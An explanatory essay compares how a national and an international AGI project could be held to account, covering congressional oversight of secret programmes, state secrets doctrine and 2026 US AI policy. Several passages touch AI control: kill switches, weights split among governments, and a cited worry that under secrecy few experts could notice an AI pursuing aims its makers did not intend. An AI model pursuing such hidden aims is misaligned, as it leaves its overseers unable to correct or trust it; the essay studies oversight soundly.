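# National constitutional checks on an AGI project compared with the accountability of an international body

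## What are the two arrangements, and what does it mean to hold one to account?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. Whoever builds it first may gain a large economic and military advantage, so researchers have begun to ask who could restrain the builder. In a national AGI project, one state's government runs or directs the work, and the restraints come from that state's courts, legislature, elections and press. In an international AGI project, several governments fund and oversee the work under a treaty, and the project answers first to them. Neither kind of project openly exists yet. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, under whatever rules their home governments set.

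Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a stricter definition of AGI, under which a system must be able to do nearly all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. A government could then run its project for years, and already have systems of great military value, before it reached AGI. The question of restraint would matter throughout those years.

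### One picture of each

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a national AGI project in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably without outright nationalisation. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work there under strict vetting and constant monitoring.

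Forethought bases its proposal for an international project on Intelsat, which a group of governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would buy equity in the project, ban frontier training runs outside it, and contract the development to one or more companies. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two-thirds. The treaty would be interim, and members would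 have to settle permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Under both arrangements, American companies might do most of the research, and much of the hardware would be in the United States. The arrangements differ in who may give orders, see the records, cut off funding and switch off the machines.

### Standard, information, penalty

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as an arrangement in which some actors have a right to hold others to a standard, to judge whether they met it, and to impose a sanction if they did not. This is narrower than everyday usage, which covers almost any kind of restraint. Accountability in this sense needs a standard, information and a penalty. Suppose a law forbids an AGI project to deploy a model before an outside team has tested it. The law is the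 standard, an inspector who can read the test records supplies the information, and a legislature that can cut the project's budget, or a court that can convict its director, supplies the penalty. If any one of these is missing, the other two have little effect. For example, even a court with full power to punish cannot act on a deployment that nobody outside the project knows about.

Grant and Keohane add that the parties must generally recognise the standard and each other's roles as legitimate. A state that bombs a rival's data centre restrains the rival without holding it to account.

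They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. A check works beforehand by requiring the consent of someone with different interests, and their example is the US president's veto. Accountability works afterwards, and their example is impeachment, though fear of a later penalty can deter abuse in advance. Constitutions contain both, as does the Intelsat plan, where the divided weights are a check and the board of governments can hold managers to account. The distinction matters more for AGI than for most government activities because a project with a decisive lead might be able to ignore its overseers, leaving nobody able to impose a penalty afterwards.

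Those in power face vertical accountability when they answer to citizens, chiefly through elections and public scrutiny, and horizontal accountability when they answer to bodies of comparable standing, such as a court or legislature within a state, or a fellow member state within an organisation. A national project in a democracy would in principle face both. An international project would face a good deal of horizontal accountability, but citizens could hold it to account only indirectly, through their parliament, then their government, then the government's delegate on the board.

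### Those who gave the power and those who feel its effects

Grant and Keohane argue that much of the quarrel over international bodies comes from an unstated disagreement about who has the right to demand an answer. Under what they call delegation, that right belongs to the people or governments that entrusted someone with power, while under participation it belongs to everyone the decisions affect. Within a democracy these are largely the same people, so an election serves both purposes. In world politics the two groups differ. The World Bank answers to the governments that created and fund it, as delegation intends, and Grant and Keohane cite its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an official who antagonised the US government and had to leave. Yet the Bank also professes to empower the poor, who have no comparable power over it.

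AGI would affect nearly everyone, so the gap would be wide under either arrangement. An international project would leave out the citizens of countries that did not join, while a national project would leave out all foreigners. Strong domestic accountability can do harm in the national case, because it rewards leaders for serving their own voters at other people's expense. Grant and Keohane do not think a world parliament would close the gap. No law defines a global public with authority to act, and very few people think of themselves as belonging to one.

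Delegation can be strict or loose. An agent must do what the principal wants, while a trustee, such as a judge, may defy those who appointed them as long as the decision stays within the purposes of the office. The director of an AGI project would face technical decisions that no legislature or board could specify in advance, so the role would tend towards trusteeship. Trustees are harder to hold to account because an overseer has to show that they breached a duty, not just that they made an unwelcome decision.

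### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane list seven ways in which organisations and officials in world politics are held to account in practice. They did not write about AI, so the last two columns of the table are an extrapolation.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | Penalty | In a national AGI project | In an international AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation, over subordinates | Lost career prospects | President over project director | Director over staff |
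| Supervisory | One organisation over another, such as states over the World Bank | Limits on action, loss of office | Legislative committees | Board of member governments |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget cuts | Legislature, through appropriations | Member states, by withholding contributions |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower authority to criminal punishment | Domestic courts | Whatever courts or panels the treaty provides |
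| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer capital, lost sales | Shareholders and customers of the contractors | The same, plus outside investors in the project |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Lost cooperation | Allied governments, other laboratories | Other international bodies, other laboratories |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Lost prestige | Opinion at home and abroad | Opinion in member states and beyond |

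Grant and Keohane left elections off their list because no global institution is subject to them. An international project would also lack this check.

The hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal mechanisms rest mainly on delegation, and the other three on participation. The mechanisms also differ in the information they need. A supervisor or a court can act on documents that only a few people may read, while investors, peers, voters and the public can act only on what is widely known. In a classified project, where only people with clearances may see the information, the market, peer and reputational mechanisms would therefore weaken first, along with elections. Most of the work of holding the project to account would fall to a small number of officials, legislators and judges with clearances.

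Grant and Keohane conclude from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund that multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. Member governments supervise these organisations closely and control their money. But the organisations answer mainly to a few powerful governments, and ordinary publics have little part in the process. A powerful democracy answers to its own citizens, but the only consistent checks on how it treats outsiders are peer pressure and loss of reputation. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq, but the United States went ahead with few consequences for itself.

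It is uncertain how far this finding applies to AGI. The organisations that Grant and Keohane studied lend money or settle trade disputes, and their largest members can discipline them because they are weaker than those members. Grant and Keohane call sanctions the weak point of global accountability, because only the powerful can impose them. An international body that controlled the most capable AI might not stay weaker than its members, and the reason for the finding would then no longer hold.

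### Four positions

The argument for trusting a national project is that its institutions have lasted a long time. Aschenbrenner calls it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who preferred long-tested institutions to untested designs. He argues that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that laws, courts and norms, including generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders, have prevented this for hundreds of years. He adds that the country does not keep its nuclear weapons in check by letting rival companies own arsenals, and that the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. The test he means is presumably that of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days.

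That argument makes a comparison with companies, so it provides little evidence against a treaty organisation. Aschenbrenner hopes for a coalition of democracies, partly because it would add checks, and he presents his main claim as a forecast that the government will step in. His favourite precedent, the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, is also awkward for him because neither Congress at large nor even the vice president knew of it during the Second World War. He concedes this and suggests that the Senate should confirm an AGI project's key officials. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which sets out what a US national project would need, goes further. It acknowledges that nobody designed traditional checks and balances for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and calls for robust oversight. A national project would be subject to the courts and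 Congress, but their control over it would depend on how much they were allowed to know.

Forethought expects control by several governments to guard against autocracy. *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI might become so powerful during a fast takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress driven largely by AI doing AI research, that it was in effect a world government. Avoiding autocracy would then matter more than almost anything else, and with several governments in control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian. Forethought's note on the Intelsat plan adds that every member will fear domination by the others and will demand safeguards from the start. It also argues that leaders of democracies who want to rule as autocrats are fairly rare, so the median leader of a coalition is much less likely to be one than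 a leader picked at random.

To see how much the median matters, suppose that one democratic leader in ten would take absolute power if given the chance. A national project then runs a 10 per cent risk of having such a leader in charge. If nine governments vote as equals and their leaders' characters are independent, the chance that at least five of the leaders would take absolute power is about 0.09 per cent. Both assumptions make the coalition look safer than it would be. Authoritarian politics can spread from one country to another, and under Forethought's voting rules the United States alone would decide most routine matters, so the median leader on those matters is the American president.

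Forethought gives two reasons for including only democracies. It estimates that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. These arguments concern the diversity of represented views and the likelihood of autocracy, and neither provides a way for outsiders to demand an answer. Forethought publishes both notes as unfinished work, and the drawbacks it lists include bureaucracy, weaker information security and the danger of falling behind competitors.

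Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that written rules could make either kind of project safe. Their paper for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Competitors have the expertise to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which spreads the technology, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself. Merging the projects would tie AI development more closely to the US government, which is led by a single president. A single project could have safeguards such as transparency rules and limits on its authority, but these would be policies, which are easier to reverse than competition is to escape. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but stress how unsure they are.

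Hadshar and Davidson do not compare national with international control, but their argument gives reasons both for and against the international option. A board of several governments would make the project less closely tied to one president. But the Intelsat plan would also ban frontier training outside the project in every member country, which would remove more of the competitors their argument relies on.

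In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of a host country, with shares open to buyers worldwide, including foreign governments. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to expropriate them. Like Aschenbrenner, Bostrom appeals to tested institutions, though different ones. He expects property rights and company law, which are old and well understood, to hold up better under strain than a new structure would.

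Bostrom also contests the idea that a government project would be more representative. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of humanity, so a nationalised US project would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. He measures this inequality with a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone holds the same share, to nearly 1, when one person holds everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people divide all influence equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, or about 0.96 for a US project. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. The gap is small, and the coefficient measures how widely people hold a stake, not whether they can restrain management. Shareholders vote by wealth, and Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little say. He also expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in a fast takeoff. His remedies include government representatives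 inside the company, an oversight board or a public-private partnership, each of which would make his model somewhat more like a national project.

### Where things stand in December 2026

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, no government or international body was openly running a frontier AGI effort, and US policy has not created one since. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same day he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies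 agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a committee of each board review the findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord sets a loose standard and provides some information, most of which stays within the company, but it has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so its announced line of accountability is hierarchical and stays inside the executive.

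Governments are discussing AI with each other but have no joint AGI project. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

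## Can a legislature oversee an AI programme that is kept secret?

Congress kept all its formal powers during the Manhattan Project (1942–1945). It voted the money and could have summoned officials or cut off funds, but almost none of its members knew the project existed. The precedent still appeals to people in government. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a similar programme for advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

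### Two billion dollars without a debate

The atomic bomb cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. The War Department took most of the money from broad headings in the army's budget, such as "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", which did not reveal that it was for a new weapon. By early 1944 the sums were too large to get through Congress without explanation. On 18 February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, met three leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. They described the weapon, warned that Germany might be ahead, and gave the cost so far and an estimate of the total. The three congressmen promised to get the money approved without awkward questions. In June, four senior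 senators received a similar briefing. The two briefings covered seven of the 531 members of Congress, and by then the main plants were already well advanced.

Senator Harry Truman chaired the committee that investigated waste in war production, so he had a better claim than most to an explanation. In June 1943 his staff were asking about a huge plant near Pasco, Washington, whose secret purpose was to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned Truman to say that he himself was one of very few people who knew what the plant was for, and Truman agreed to drop the matter. Truman had heard a rumour, though, and in July he wrote to a friend that the plant would make an explosive for a secret weapon. He asked again in March 1944, and Stimson again refused to tell him. Truman officially learned of the project only on 12 April 1945, the evening he became president. He had his first full briefing on 25 April,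 103 days before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Pressure from ordinary members had some effect. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, kept asking what the money was for, and in May 1945 the army took him and four colleagues round the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They could then judge whether the builders were wasting money, but neither they nor the seven leaders had any part in deciding whether to build the bomb or how to use it. Meanwhile, the secrecy that kept most of Congress uninformed did not stop Soviet intelligence from getting a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it at Los Alamos.

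### The remedy of 1946

After the war, Congress gave itself a legal right to information about the nuclear programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its work. In 1954 Congress placed a similar duty on the Defense Department for its atomic activities. Unlike most joint committees, the committee could send bills to the floor of both houses, and it had its own staff with security clearances. It later gained the power to authorise the commission's construction budget and, from 1963, its entire budget.

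The committee could therefore find faults that nobody without access to secret information would have seen. In late 1960 several members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, where the main obstacle to unauthorised use was a lone American sentry. Their report to President Kennedy helped persuade him to order electronic locks for such weapons in 1962. The committee also held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 and 1959, where scientists from outside the government could speak.

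The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a much weaker critic of the programme's aims. Its leaders wanted more bombs and more reactors, and they often pushed the Atomic Energy Commission to go faster. During the secret debate of 1949 over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied hard in favour. The public heard of the debate only because another member, Edwin Johnson, mentioned the weapon on television. By the 1970s critics saw the committee as a protector of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Secrecy probably made the committee more protective, because opponents of nuclear power could not read much of what its members read, and the members heard mainly from the people they were supposed to oversee.

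The committee, then, succeeded in informing Congress, and was a great improvement on 1944, but it did less well at representing people who doubted the programme. An AI committee made up mainly of members eager to beat China could likewise be very well informed but represent doubters poorly.

### Who in Congress may know today

The president controls most of the system for classifying information as secret. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, allows the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority to mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage they expect its disclosure to cause. The order forbids them to use classification to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely see enough to tell whether they have done so. Members of Congress are eligible for classified information because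 of their office, so they don't need clearances, but their aides do. In practice, the executive still decides which members need to know a particular secret.

A special access programme is a classified programme that limits who may know of it more tightly than its secrecy level requires. If the Defense Department ran an AGI project, it would very probably make it a special access programme. The number of legislators who learned of the project would then depend on its legal category.

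| Activity | What the law requires | Who in Congress is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Special access programme in the Defense Department | Notice 30 days before it starts, then yearly reports | Armed services and appropriations committees |
| Waived special access programme | The secretary of defence may leave it out of the regular reports | Chair and senior minority member of each of those committees |
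| Intelligence activity | The president must keep Congress "fully and currently informed" | The two intelligence committees |
| Covert action with limited notice | A written finding by the president, normally before the action begins | The "Gang of Eight" |

The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders in each house and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may limit notice of a covert action to these eight members. A covert action is an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the United States' role. Training a model would not count as one, but using the model to sabotage a rival's laboratory might. Since 2010, when the president limits notice in this way, the rest of the intelligence committees must also receive a general description of the finding that authorises the action.

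When only a few legislators are told about a secret programme, they can do little about it. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of communications. He could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he wrote "I am neither a technician nor an attorney" and said he could not evaluate the programme. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. A secret AI programme would be even harder to oversee, because judging whether a model is safe takes specialists, time and access to the test results. A committee chair who does find a problem must also win votes from colleagues who may not know the programme exists.

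Spending is also partly secret. The US government publishes the total for its national intelligence programme, $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, but puts the breakdown in classified annexes to the spending bills. Members of Congress can read these in a secure room, but few do. An AGI project within that budget could grow much larger before most legislators noticed, though one that cost trillions, as Aschenbrenner expects, would be too large to hide there.

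### The Senate's study of CIA detention

The CIA began to hold and interrogate suspected terrorists in secret prisons in 2002. At first it briefed only the leaders of the intelligence committees. The full Senate committee learned of the interrogation programme on 6 September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush announced it publicly. In December 2007 the press reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate.

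Its staff worked through more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records, and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. They counted at least 119 prisoners, of whom at least 26 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. They also examined the 20 cases that the CIA had cited most often as proof that harsh interrogation worked, comparing what it had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress with its internal records. The committee judged that none of the 20 supported the claim. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied that it had systematically misled anyone. Most Republicans on the committee also rejected the main conclusions, and complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officers involved.

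The CIA had ways to slow the Senate staff's work. It made them read the records in a building it controlled, and paid contractors to screen every page first. In 2010 it removed more than 900 documents or pages that it had already handed over. The White House withheld about 9,400 more documents without formally claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice secret. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's side of the shared computer network, and the agency's lawyers reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. The CIA's inspector general later found that five employees had gained improper access, and the agency's director, John Brennan, apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

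A summary of about 500 pages came out in December 2014, five years and nine months after the vote. President Obama had already ended the programme in January 2009. The study embarrassed the agency, which was a penalty of sorts, and in 2015 Congress restricted all government interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. But the full text remains classified, and when control of the Senate changed in 2015, the new chairman asked the executive to return its copies.

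The case suggests that a committee can discover a great deal if its majority cares enough and the agency has kept good records, but that the process is slow. AI tools could now read six million pages in days, but they would not have shortened the arguments over who could see which pages. In a takeoff, a delay of even a few months might mean the findings come too late to change anything.

### The framework that nobody published

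Congress already faces a smaller case of AI secrecy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring what a model can do in cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for companies whose models cross the threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outsider to catch errors.

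The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*. The White House held a closed meeting with AI companies on 4 August. Most of what outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed on such meetings. According to their accounts, collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the framework covers closed models that could threaten national security and leaves out open ones. While officials from several parts of the administration reviewed a model, the company would keep it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. "Trusted partners" would then get the model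 before the public, but the government has not named them or explained how it picks them.

This secrecy is unusual because it did not at first depend on classification. The order classifies only the measurement process, but a White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

Legislators of both parties have objected to parts of this. In June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings. He accepted that the National Security Agency should handle some risks, but asked for publication "to the extent possible". In August five Democratic senators asked for the standards, the legal authority and the names of the responsible officials within 30 days, in a letter quoted in full in the Office of Senator Mark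 R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). As vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Warner had as good a reason as anyone in the minority to expect a private explanation. But the senators could not compel an answer, because members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own.

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and on 1 September it sued. The first batch, 132 pages, arrived in mid-September with nearly everything blacked out. It disclosed almost nothing except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Meanwhile a coalition of 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible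 Innovation, or ARI (2026), had written to the president. The coalition, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, accepted that some passages might have to stay secret, but asked for publication of the rest and for full access for policymakers while Congress writes AI law.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. One entry is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, so at least part of a text that an official had called unclassified in August now counts as classified. The public cannot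 tell whether it always had a secret portion or somebody classified it later.

Congress has more legal power than Protect Democracy to obtain the seven pages. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorize withholding information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena the pages or make an agency's funding conditional on their delivery. But either step requires a majority willing to confront the president. In 1944, during a world war, the leaders of both parties chose not to ask questions, and in 2026 the president's party controlled Congress.

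### When private companies pay

The Manhattan Project could not have continued for long without money from Congress. Private companies now pay for most of the computing behind frontier AI, and a few of them spend several times what the bomb cost, in today's money, every year. An agency can test or use their models with comparatively little public money. The 2026 order relied on existing appropriations, so Congress never voted on the review scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the order's clearinghouse, where companies and agencies share information about software flaws.

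An executive can defy a legislature's refusal to fund a programme if it can find money elsewhere. In October 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Staff of President Reagan's National Security Council kept the Contras supplied with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. They had to hide this from Congress, and its exposure badly damaged the administration. A president who relied on a willing AI company's data centres might need to hide much less, because the company would be spending its own money on its own product.

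Congress would still have other means of pressure. It can subpoena a company, which cannot claim executive privilege, and it can tax, license or prohibit what the company does. It can also withhold a law that the project needs. The clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, depends on a 2015 statute that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and in August the Senate voted to extend it only to 11 December. According to Protect Democracy's court filing, a senior official conceded that without the statute "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Short extensions like this give Congress regular opportunities to demand answers, as annual budgets do. This leverage works only where the executive needs new legislation, and a company with enough chips and a cooperative president might need very little.

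### How much secrecy does the work need?

Some parts of an AI programme need strict secrecy. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and a thief who copied them would have the finished system, whereas a country that stole the plans for the atomic bomb still had to make the plutonium. Researchers can also explain a valuable training method in a short conversation. If the government published its exact tests and thresholds for dangerous cyber skills, developers could tune a model to score just below the line, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the defenders. Sharing secrets with legislators and their aides adds to the risk. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper on the hydrogen bomb on a night train to Washington. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had sent it to him as part of a history they were writing.

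None of this is a reason to keep secret a programme's existence, its rules or the names of those in charge. In August 1945, within a week of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, a general history of the bomb project that described the physics and the organisation but left out the weapon's design. The equivalent for AI would be to guard weights, methods and unpatched software flaws, and to publish how capable the systems are, who may use them and what rules they follow. Publishing even this much is risky, because news of a large lead could prompt rivals to speed up, steal or attack.

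Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy makes both loss of control over AI and seizure of power more likely. He feared that a company, perhaps together with the executive branch, would automate its research and tell the public little until its systems were far ahead. Few experts would then be able to notice if the AI was pursuing aims its makers had not intended, and those few would be under pressure to keep going and inclined to think well of their own work. A very small group would also control a workforce of AIs that nobody outside could match.

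A legislative committee with security clearance could provide only part of the oversight needed. It could find out that a president was using AGI against political opponents, provided its members were honest and saw the right records. But it could not replace the hundreds of outside researchers who might find a flaw in the developers' safety argument. To get their scrutiny, the project would have to publish technical evidence, or at least admit many more scientists than security officers would like.

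### A joint committee on AI

Many congressional committees have responsibility for AI, but none has the standing that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. In November 2026 a senator proposed a select committee on AI while Senate Democrats debated how to set limits quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposes a committee of both houses, arguing that the automation of AI research is too urgent a threat for the usual pace. On 7 December Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) called for a bipartisan joint committee with power over legislation and oversight, modelled on the nuclear committee of the 1940s.

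A select committee often can only investigate and recommend, so power over legislation is worth seeking for this one, even though existing committees will be reluctant to give up their share of the subject. Agencies and companies would also have to brief one committee instead of a dozen, which should make them more willing to share secrets and leave them fewer excuses for withholding them. But a single committee would also concentrate the risk of capture, which Congress could reduce by rotating the members, reserving places for sceptics, and giving the minority a right to demand documents.

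Copying the 1946 wording would leave a large gap. The Atomic Energy Commission owned nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, so requiring one agency to keep Congress informed covered almost the whole field. Companies hold most of the important facts about AI. An equivalent duty would have to bind developers directly, as well as every agency that tests or uses their models, and cover unreleased systems that companies use internally.

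## Will courts review what a government does with frontier AI?

A congressional committee can open an inquiry whenever its majority wants one, but an American court has to wait for somebody to sue. The claimant must show that the government has harmed them or is about to. If the evidence is secret, they must also overcome the state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would harm national security. Even then they face judicial deference, a court's practice of accepting the executive's judgement instead of forming its own. In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's blacklisting of an AI company and reached opposite results.

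### Proving an injury that is secret

Claimants in a federal court need standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that allowed the government to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Their work involved talking to people the government was likely to watch, but none of the challengers could prove that it had intercepted a call.

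The Supreme Court threw the case out by five votes to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the claimants' fears depended on a chain of guesses: the government would target their contacts, use this law rather than another to do so, get the secret surveillance court's approval, and succeed in intercepting communications that included the claimants. Some claimants had paid to fly abroad and talk in person, but the Court refused to count that expense as an injury because they could not show that the harm they were avoiding was imminent. The Court also held that even if nobody else could sue, that was no reason to let these claimants do so.

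Later that year Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order that required part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Officials confirmed the order was genuine. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could show that the government held its records, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. The rules on standing had hardly changed since *Clapper*, but the claimants in that case had no leaked document to rely on.

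People harmed by a secret AI system could be in the same position as the *Clapper* claimants. Suppose an agency used a model to read millions of messages and rank the senders for investigation. Someone near the top of the list might be asked extra questions at an airport but have no way to connect them with a ranking they had never heard of.

### The state secrets privilege

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, and the widows of three civilians among them sued. When they asked for the official accident report, the Air Force would not show it even to the trial judge, who therefore ruled in the widows' favour. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court reversed without reading the report.

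*The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) sets out the test courts have used since *Reynolds*. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe. In *Reynolds*, the Court thought the widows had less need for the report because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. Judges have sometimes read the documents in private, but a judge who is satisfied by the government's description should not. Once a judge accepts the privilege, it is absolute, however badly the plaintiff needs the evidence.

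The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the dead men found it on the internet in 2000. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and missing heat shields that Air Force orders had required. It gave no details of the secret equipment. The families asked for the case to be reopened, arguing that the government had deceived the courts, but they lost. In 2004 a district judge thought the report might reasonably have revealed something about Air Force engineering at the height of the Cold War. That is possible, but the report was also embarrassing, and a judge who read it in 1953 could have removed any sensitive lines and given the widows the rest.

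Sometimes the privilege ends a case. The Supreme Court ruled in *Totten v. United States* (1876) that the estate of a Civil War spy could not sue for his pay because the contract was secret. In 2011 it applied similar reasoning to a dispute over a stealth aircraft. The contractors had a plausible defence against the government's claim that they had broken the contract, but trying that defence in court would have disclosed stealth technology, so the Court left both sides where they had stood before the suit. If an AI company working on a classified AGI project accused the government of breaking a promise about how it would use a model, a court could likewise refuse to decide the claim. As Elsea and Liu note, only the government can claim or waive the privilege.

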